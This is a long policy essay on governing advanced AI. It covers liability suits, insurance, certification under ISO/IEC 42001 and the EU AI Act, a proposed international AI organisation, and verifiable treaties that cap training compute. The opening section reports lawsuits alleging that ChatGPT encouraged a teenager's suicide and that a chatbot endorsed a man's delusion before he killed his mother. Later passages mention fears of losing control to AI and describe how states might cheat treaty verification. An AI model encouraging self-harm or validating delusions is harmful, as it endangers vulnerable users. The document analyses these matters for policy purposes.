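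Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over claims such as wrongful death and mental distress. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Another suit alleges that a chatbot endorsed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her.

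These cases show what a claimant can uncover. The Raine complaint describes the company's launch schedule and internal disagreements, although the family could have sued over the chatbot's behaviour alone. Ramakrishnan explains that claimants have reason to look for such evidence because juries tend to award more when a company has behaved badly. A court hearing can therefore work as a forum in Bovens's sense, unless the case settles first.

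California has removed one possible defence by law. A defendant there can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants states to go much further and has drafted two bills for them to adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months. One missed alarm would fall far below the threshold, but the same fault in a general-purpose model might reach it by killing patients in enough hospitals.

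The bill would make every frontier developer that contributed to the model liable for the full damages, and let them divide the amount among themselves afterwards. A developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those that modified versions cause. Hospitals and other deployers would be exempt from this liability, and contracts that shift the developer's liability to them would be void. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

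That argument is strong, but the bill does not require insurance. In the $500 billion example, the developer would still save $25 million by declining the precaution, so it would decline. The bill would be more effective against disasters that cost a few billion dollars, because a large developer could pay for them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no such threshold for harm and would matter more in everyday cases. It would define frontier models as products, settling the question that American courts have left open. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider how well the developer had tested and secured it, and whether a person could really have stopped it in time. An override button would not be enough if nobody could use it under working conditions.

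Developers would also have to keep records made at the time, including test results and incident reports, for at least six years. If they could not produce them, the court could infer that the missing records were unfavorable to them. This would address Germer's complaint that the FRONTIER Act does not secure such records. Deployers would bear part of the cost, because a hospital whose own conduct contributed to the harm could be liable alongside the developer for all of the harm.

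### What insurers need to know

An insurer can make accidents less likely by charging careless customers more, but only if it knows how often accidents happen, what they cost, which customers are careful and which precautions work. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can learn enough about most AI systems to do this. Their evidence comes from two decades of insurance against cyberattacks.

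Cyber insurers lacked data because companies rarely had to report attacks. At first they covered little except breaches of personal data, which state laws required companies to disclose. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response. They assessed customers mostly through questionnaires that missed important technical details, and were reluctant to ask for more in case the customer went to a competitor. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so better security often earned no discount.

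Insurers also learned less from their own claims than one might expect. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been missing, because a claimant might later use the record in court.

AI can also concentrate an insurer's risk, because many of its customers may rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and the total will seldom be more than double that. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single fault would affect every one of them, the average is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a $10 billion loss about once a century, which could bankrupt the insurer.

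Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves the customer and the insurer to argue after an accident about whether it is covered.

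Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a chatbot or similar tool performs worse than expected and someone sues. These products suit a business with a faulty chatbot but are not designed to cover a $500 billion disaster.

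Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do well with risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide. For other risks, they fear insurers will help developers avoid lawsuits without making their models safer, for example by bringing in lawyers early or requiring safeguards that are mostly for show. They prefer California's approach of first making companies report incidents, because the data would help insurers as well as governments. The confidential reports in the FRONTIER Act would not help insurers unless the government shared enough detail for them to use.

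### Whether liability makes developers look away

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that liability can punish a developer for studying its own product. Suppose one company tests its model for a danger, finds signs of it and discusses them in a memo, while a rival never tests for it. If both models later cause the same accident, the memo is evidence that the first company knew about the risk, and a jury may add punitive damages against it, while the rival can say that it did not know.

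This happens in other industries, but drug and car makers also have regulators who force them to test. Frontier AI developers mostly have no such regulators, and society depends on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem. A company would have to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, but evidence of bad conduct would still increase what a jury awards. Evidence that a model caused the harm would become even more damaging, because it would be all the claimant needed. A developer might even prefer to release a model's weights. It keeps logs when customers use the model on its own servers, but if a criminal runs a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was.

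Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures add extra damages when a developer failed to investigate a risk, disclose a harm or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had neglected independent checks could be personally liable. These changes would penalize developers and directors for remaining ignorant of risks. Under the institute's similar product liability bill, a court would count poor testing as a sign of a defect. Ramakrishnan still doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks in advance and give independent parties the power to check.

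Weil thinks regulation is worse than liability at producing knowledge about safety. A regulator can require safety practices that already exist, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliable. A developer that must pay for every accident has a reason to invent better practices, whereas one that only has to be reasonably careful can just match its competitors. Both arguments are plausible, and they concern different stages of the work. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent the accidents it already suspects could happen, and a duty to investigate makes it look for others.

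They also disagree about what strict liability would do to useful products. Ramakrishnan worries that developers would hold back models whose benefits go largely to other people, because they would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the gain. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly. That works in theory, but a government would have to estimate the benefits, which it is unlikely to do accurately for a general-purpose model.

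Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that expanding developers' liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many injured people already have health insurance. If developers become liable for far more injuries, they will buy more liability insurance and raise their prices, so customers will pay twice for much of the same cover. For instance, if strict liability prevented $3 of expected injury per customer each year but added $5 to the price for duplicate cover, customers would be $2 worse off.

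This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to every AI product. It is weaker where health insurers can recover their costs from the developer and pass the savings on, and health insurance doesn't replace a dead parent's income. The argument hardly applies to a catastrophe, in which most victims may never have bought the product.

Liability is also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most claims settle before a court can clarify the law. Weil therefore wants legislatures to set the rules early, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

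Any such law would fail to address some harms, even if judgments were easy to enforce abroad. A court can't easily put a price on damage to an election. Weil also describes a case in which one company releases a model's weights, foreign laboratories learn from them, and a rival rushes out an unsafe product in response. The victims could sue the rival, but no court would hold the first company responsible for prompting the rival's release. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open-weight releases directly.

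## The case for certification recognised across borders

Lawsuits come after the harm, and a judgment may be impossible to enforce against a developer in another country. A certificate can help a hospital earlier, while it is still choosing an alarm. A recognised body tests the product or inspects the company that makes it, and the hospital's government accepts the result even if that body is abroad. Supporters think governments can protect people this way while still disagreeing about most of AI policy.

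Suppose country A allows an alarm to miss 2 emergencies in every 100, and country B allows 5. Under the usual mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in B tests the alarm against A's limit and A accepts the result. Neither country changes its rules, and A only has to trust B's laboratories to be competent and honest. The two countries could go further and admit any alarm that meets either limit. A would then have to tolerate up to 3 more missed emergencies in every 100, which few health ministers would want to defend.

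Recognition also saves money. If an assessment cost $1 million and ten countries recognised it, a developer would pay $1 million instead of $10 million for ten assessments that cover much the same question. If each country required its own, the developer might decide not to offer its system in the smaller ones.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI governance to grow into a patchwork of overlapping institutions with different members. They think this suits AI, partly because a small group of countries can start work on one problem without waiting for a treaty. They also warn that a patchwork leaves gaps and lets governments choose whichever institution they like best. Certification has a similar problem, because a developer could take its alarm to the most lenient laboratory in any member country, and patients in all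 the others would then depend on that laboratory.

### The chain behind a certificate

The usual remedy for lenient laboratories is to have another organisation assess them. Certification starts from a standard, a written list of requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose voting members are national standards bodies, has published more than 24,500 standards. A certification body checks a product or company against the standard and issues the certificate. An accreditation body examines the certification body's skills, procedures and conflicts of interest. Accreditation bodies from different countries then evaluate one another and agree to treat each other's decisions as equivalent, under an arrangement that began with the International Accreditation Forum.

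*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a chain works for timber. More than 40 certification bodies apply the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and a single accreditation body oversees them. Certifiers also track the wood from one owner to the next, because certified wood looks the same as any other. The International Electrotechnical Commission runs a similar system for electrical goods. It has testing bodies review one another's work and forbids countries to repeat a test. Without that ban, a government could use extra tests to keep out foreign products.

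This system spares the hospital from having to investigate a certifier on another continent. It only has to confirm that a body in the arrangement has accredited the certifier for the right subject. (The licences for IVOs in the FRONTIER Act would do a similar job within the United States.)

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is probably the best-known standard that an AI company can be certified to. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, classes it as a management-system standard. The certifier examines how an organisation runs its AI work, looking for a written policy, clear duties, a procedure for assessing risks, internal audits, and evidence that managers fix the problems they find.

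The certificate therefore shows that a management system exists and that the organisation appeared to be following it when the certifier visited. It doesn't show that any particular model is safe, since the standard doesn't limit, for example, how many emergencies an alarm may miss.

Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the firm whose chief executive later criticised the vague wording of the White House accord. An American body had accredited Schellman for the work. A customer can check both who certified Anthropic and who accredited the certifier, which is impossible with a company's own pledge, but would learn little from this about how Anthropic's models behave.

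A case from medicine shows the danger of relying too heavily on a certified management system. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The company hid the silicone before the certifier's scheduled visits. Surgeons put the implants into hundreds of thousands of women in many countries before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

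In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn of two common failures. A company may display the certification symbol without putting the requirements into practice, or the programme may not achieve its goals. For example, an AI developer could hold risk meetings only when a certifier is due, or hold them sincerely every week and still miss a dangerous ability. They recommend that certification emphasise governance criteria that stay useful over time, such as ethics training for developers, and that certifiers adjust the technical criteria as AI changes. That seems sensible, but a hospital would learn less about its alarm from the governance criteria than from the technical ones.

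### How the EU assesses high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is the largest working attempt to apply this approach to AI. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment, after which it can sell the system in all 27 member countries. The European Commission's *Article 43* and *EU AI Act conformity assessment* explain how the procedure varies by type of system.

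| What the provider sells | Who assesses it | When the main rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses such as hiring, education, essential services and policing | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the EU's technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
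| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is a certifier that a member state has designated. Article 43 has providers assess their own AI systems for hiring and education, although Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating these too. So a company that makes software for sorting job applicants can assess its own product, sign a declaration and start selling. It must keep documents that a regulator can demand later, and it risks a fine if they are false. These duties make self-assessment stronger than a voluntary pledge, but it isn't independent certification.

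The hospital's alarm would get a stricter check, because software that monitors vital signs normally counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A notified body would examine it before a European hospital could buy it. Medical device law already requires this, and the AI Act will add requirements specific to AI.

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn such words into something a provider can test. A provider that follows them gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on how providers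 manage quality, came out in October 2026. The others are still in development.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because the standards and many national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU only gave itself more time. But some delay was hard to avoid, because providers can't easily prove that they meet standards that are still unfinished.

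An exemption for older systems prolongs the effects of the delay. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can go on selling the same model without new certification as long as the design stays unchanged. An alarm first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although medical device law would still apply. The exemption also gives the provider a reason not to improve the alarm, since a significant redesign would make it subject to the full rules.

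There may also be too few certifiers. For 18 months, the Omnibus lets notified bodies for other regulated products assess AI under certain conditions without a separate designation under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply, so these bodies will need that designation just as demand rises.

The EU AI Act also allows mutual recognition. A certifier outside the EU can do a notified body's work if it meets equivalent requirements and its country has an agreement with the EU. A government that dislikes the Act could still sign such an agreement, and its companies could then get European approval at home.

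### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act doesn't require a certificate for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document the models, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers must also test models with "systemic risk" for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom European officials can question.

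A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties, including how to assign responsibility for severe risks within a company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must decide who oversees the risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the controls are working. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The White House accord also asks for an internal team, but managers could meet its deadline with a team too small to do the job.

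OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the Act, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but has to find its own way to show that it does.

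Signing does not bring a presumption of conformity, because only technical standards can do that. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California.

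The EU has built a system of supervision for frontier models. That may protect Europeans well, but it gives other governments little to recognise, because it produces no certificate that a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta could ask a developer to show.

### Certifying governments

A foreign certificate is less useful if nobody in the issuing country enforces the rules behind it. Trager and colleagues therefore propose certifying governments rather than companies. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would judge whether each country supervises civilian AI properly. It would not cover military or intelligence systems.

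The process would begin with the countries that already regulate advanced AI. They would help others to set up regulators, and together they would agree on minimum standards. A group of willing states would then create the IAIO, possibly without a treaty. (ISO came into being without one.)

Each country would write the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which each country would license AI companies, models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company, so a developer that avoided the licence would struggle to train a large model.

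The IAIO would then examine each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, already does something similar. It checks whether a country's measures achieve 11 practical outcomes and puts countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list.

Trade restrictions would make certification hard to ignore. Members would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting advanced chips and models to it. Under a stricter option, a country would have to adopt these restrictions to be certified, so a member that refused would risk losing its own certificate. That would discourage governments from leaving it to others to punish rule-breakers, as they often hope to do.

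This could change the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a state gained 1 by racing while its rival was careful. If racing also lost it foreign markets worth more than 1, the state would do better to be careful as long as its rival was. A small country that depends on exports would easily lose that much. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, would lose less because their home markets are enormous. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, others could follow, weakening or ending the stricter arrangement.

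Under this plan, the family in the hospital case would have a new recourse through their government, which could presumably complain to the IAIO if the developer's regulator had ignored repeated warnings about the alarm. The IAIO could then withdraw the certificate of the regulator's country, so the regulator would answer to a forum outside its own country. The family would still need a court to get compensation.

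### What works in aviation and may not work for AI

Civil aviation is the closest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits how well each government oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft. It publishes the results but leaves penalties to national authorities. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, assesses for itself whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards. If a government falls short, the FAA can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. Even a well-run airline can suffer for its government's failure, so it has good reason to press for better inspectors at home.

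| | Aviation | The proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the minimum standards | ICAO | The IAIO, with national regulators and companies |
| Who supervises companies | National authorities | National regulators, or the IAIO if a country asks |
| Who assesses the supervisors | ICAO, and separately the FAA | The IAIO, and possibly leading AI states |
| What happens to a country that fails | Others can refuse its airlines | Members refuse its AI products and may withhold chips |
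| What help a weak regulator gets | Training and visiting experts | Training, visiting experts and direct monitoring of its companies |

ICAO standards work even between rivals. China, for example, accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the country that issued it applied requirements at least as strict as ICAO's. ICAO also helps countries that fail to meet its standards. After auditing Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it arranged for experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train people there.

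But the great powers largely share an interest in safe flying, and none of them gains a military advantage from another country's badly maintained aircraft. They do compete over AI, and Trager and colleagues expect some governments to see the IAIO's monitoring as a chance to learn what their rivals' companies can do.

Secrecy also makes it harder to set standards. An aviation inspector can judge how a country licenses its pilots without learning how to build a jet engine, but AI standards may depend on technical details that developers keep secret. If a developer discovers a method that produces equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold ought to fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³, but the IAIO won't know this unless the developer or its government reveals that the method exists.

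Trager and colleagues would reduce the danger by having each company's home government supervise it. A state could also recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining why it was necessary, much as states share intelligence with nuclear inspectors without revealing their sources. They admit other members might find such a recommendation less persuasive.

Software is also harder to stop at a border. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can detain it, but people can use a foreign model over the internet or download its weights. The ban on products whose supply chains include uncertified AI would be even harder to enforce. If a factory had used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes, a customs officer could not tell by examining the car. Companies would have to keep records of the AI they used, much as timber merchants do for wood, and some would falsify them.

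In aviation, investigators can also recover the wreckage after a crash, and regulators have decades of accidents from which to learn what good oversight looks like. By contrast, a poor AI regulator might go unnoticed for years, because many of the failures it allowed would look like ordinary mistakes by a nurse or a loan officer.

### Government institutes and their joint tests

Countries will accept each other's results more easily if their laboratories test in the same way. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors were mostly Chinese, lists the network and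 its joint testing among America's efforts on AI safety.

In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to make things up. In 2025 members also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Members ran the exercises mainly to compare testing methods, and did not pass or fail any system.

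Small differences in test method can change the reported result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries. A laboratory that allows one attempt will usually report that the model failed. A laboratory that allows ten independent attempts will usually report that the model can break in, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both reports would be accurate, but governments could not sensibly recognise each other's results until they agreed on the number of attempts.

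The network issues no certificates, and its members do not have to accept one another's findings. It is still a useful start because agreeing on how to run a test is much easier than agreeing on which models to ban.

### Objections

Industry strongly influences standards. Companies can afford to send experts to years of committee meetings, while a patients' group usually can't. This matters more for a standard that sets how accurate a medical alarm must be than for one that defines a file format. The Forest Stewardship Council offers a partial remedy, since its general assembly gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power. An AI body could copy this, but members who weren't engineers would still need independent experts to tell them which industry proposals were too weak.

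A certificate can also last longer than the version of the model that a laboratory tested. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for AI in products and four years for biometric systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. If a supplier updated the alarm every month, the hospital could be using the sixtieth version by the time a five-year certificate expired. The suspension rule that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits would help with this too.

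Poorer countries could gain from certification, because they could rely on foreign laboratories instead of paying for their own. But an alarm that performed well in tests on German patients may do worse in a hospital where patients have different illnesses and nurses record vital signs less often. A country would still need to be able to check whether a foreign test suited its conditions.

The IAIO plan would be riskier for them, since a country that could not afford a competent regulator might lose access to chips and models. Trager and colleagues would let such a country ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while keeping the job of imposing penalties itself. That would remove much of the cost, but countries could still lose trade for failing to meet standards they had little part in writing. Klein and Patrick note that policymakers from the Global South are underrepresented in prominent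 AI initiatives, where discussion has centred more on risks than on development.

The hardest problem is the lack of a settled test for the most severe risks. A laboratory can certify a kettle because engineers know which faults cause electric shocks. Verma and colleagues find that AI auditors lack standard tools and metrics, and there is no agreed score above which a frontier model is considered too dangerous to release. Trager and colleagues' plan depends on international agreement about minimum standards. Without that agreement, the IAIO could certify that a country's regulator was well staffed and followed its own rules, but those rules might still let a dangerous model through.

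Governments could begin by recognising narrow claims. An accredited laboratory could certify the result that a named version of a model obtained on a specified test, with a stated number of attempts. Each country could then decide whether that result was good enough. Certifying the model as "safe" would be premature, and might lead a hospital to stop asking questions about it.

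## The case for a treaty that states can verify

A hospital can refuse to buy an uncertified alarm, but certification can't protect its patients from a dangerous model that someone abroad trains and loses control of. Supporters of a treaty argue that if one careless project anywhere could harm everyone, rules that don't cover every project may leave most of the danger in place.

Suppose ten companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a global disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If eight of them cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 2.8%, most of which comes from the two that did nothing. But if those two use their rivals' caution to race ahead, and their risk grows to 5% each, the total is 10.5%, which is higher than before anyone took precautions. Supporters of a treaty conclude that the leading AI states must bind themselves, bring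 in the others and check that everyone complies.

### From early warnings to a halt

Some of the companies that a treaty would restrain want governments to prepare for one, although neither appeal described here commits a company to anything. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took their worries to the UN, where Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Jamaica Gleaner, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

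The mildest agreement would only require states to warn each other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines one in which the United States and China would declare every very large training run before it began. Both could still build whatever they liked, with less fear of a surprise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives a stricter example. Developers would have to test how much each new frontier model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and fix any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely.

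Others want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another "warning shot". *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on an American bill that would permanently ban it and create a Cabinet-level AI department to police the industry. Such a law would not bind foreign projects, whereas a treaty could.

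The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods, has drafted a treaty to halt its development. The halt proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) could last for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

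Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably do what people want, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. The 10% comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey measures how worried researchers are, and there are no past superintelligences to check their estimates against.

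Under the draft, states would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 high-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) into facilities it had declared. People could keep using existing models.

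A new international agency would track the chips and propose changes to the limits. It would answer to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The agency would have much more power than the IAIO described earlier, which would certify national regulators and would not cover military AI.

### Finding the chips and seeing what they do

Inspectors can count chips, which they can't do with algorithms. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. They think intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000 H100s, but they are less confident about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

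New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to that too.

Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know whether it is training a new model or running an old one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines ways to tell, and MIRI's *Summary* of the paper explains the main ones. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange data very quickly, so inspectors can hinder it by limiting the speed of the connections between chips. They can also look for typical patterns in power use and network traffic.

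A data centre could also keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on machines they trust. Suppose they rerun 1% of the jobs, and a cheat needs 300 false entries to hide a training run. If every false entry would fail the check, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Testing a rival's model is harder because, as in a company audit, the owner wants to protect the weights and the tester wants to protect the questions. One solution is to run the test in a secure area of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The same technology could confirm that the tested model is the one in use. MIRI warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and that AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

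### The Oxford scheme

A 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the most complete technical scheme. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, wanted one that would work even if four pessimistic assumptions came true:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency.
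- Algorithms improve quickly, so the same chips can produce far more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Suppose countries A and B have agreed on a rule about training, and A wants to show that it is obeying. Inspectors from both countries examine the hardware in A's data centre and fit its network with dedicated verification devices. For each job, these devices calculate a **cryptographic commitment**, a short string that depends on the exact code, model and data. B receives the string but can't work out the code, model or data from it. If A later changed even one number in the data, the data would no longer match the string.

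The two countries also build a neutral data centre together, and both inspect and guard it. A sends its encrypted data there, and the computers check that the data match the earlier string, so A can't substitute a harmless job for the real one. B sends its secret tests. The centre runs them and releases only the results, for example that the training run stayed below the limit, so neither country sees the other's data.

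Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these commitments without new network devices. Harack and colleagues suggest using both methods, since a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems. Either way, inspectors would have to keep monitoring the hardware, and the neutral centre would need very strong security because it would hold secrets both countries want. B would still need to count chips and use its own intelligence gathering to make sure A had no undeclared data centre.

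Harack and colleagues think it could take as little as several months to design, build and install the network devices. These don't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could manufacture them together. Adding new security features to AI chips would take several years, and a country would struggle to prove that its chips had no hidden functions. The estimate of several months covers only the devices, and the report leaves open many questions about the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale. Its estimate for checking the rules in data centres generally is a few years of serious effort.

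| What states agree to do | Can they verify it now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies by monitoring computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
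| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The fourth row matters most for a treaty on frontier models, and the answer there is currently no. States that want a treaty quickly would have to rely more on people. Baker and colleagues find that whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work could start with little preparation, although their effectiveness is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors with extensive access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. Governments would have to give foreign inspectors much more access, which makes it harder to win domestic support for a quick treaty.

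Weapons are likely to remain hard to check, because they move around and no army wants a rival to examine them. Small research teams are also difficult to monitor, since they may need only a few people and ordinary computers, and so is the way people use a permitted model. Scher and colleagues proposed limits mainly on training because the models of mid-2025 did not seem able to do much AI research. They accept that if models could do such research, states would have to monitor how people used them, which is more intrusive. The developers' appeal to pace *automated* AI development suggests that states already face this problem.

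### What happened to earlier treaties

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's weapons. MIRI's draft would need both kinds, because inspectors would have to watch both companies and the governments that might be helping them cheat.

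| Treaty and year it took effect | Inspection powers | Breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites | Iraq ran a secret weapons programme; North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 | The IAEA approved wider inspection powers in 1997; North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite international pressure |
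| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | None | The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme | Russia admitted it in 1992; talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1988 | On-site inspections for 13 years | The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied | The United States left in 2019 and the treaty ended |
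| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Routine inspections, plus challenge inspections of suspected sites | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 |

The biological convention shows that a promise without inspections does little to stop a government that wants to cheat. Inspections failed too in Iraq, because inspectors mostly looked at what the government had declared. Inspectors under an AI treaty would therefore need the power to search undeclared sites from the beginning.

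Verified arms treaties have also had successes. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

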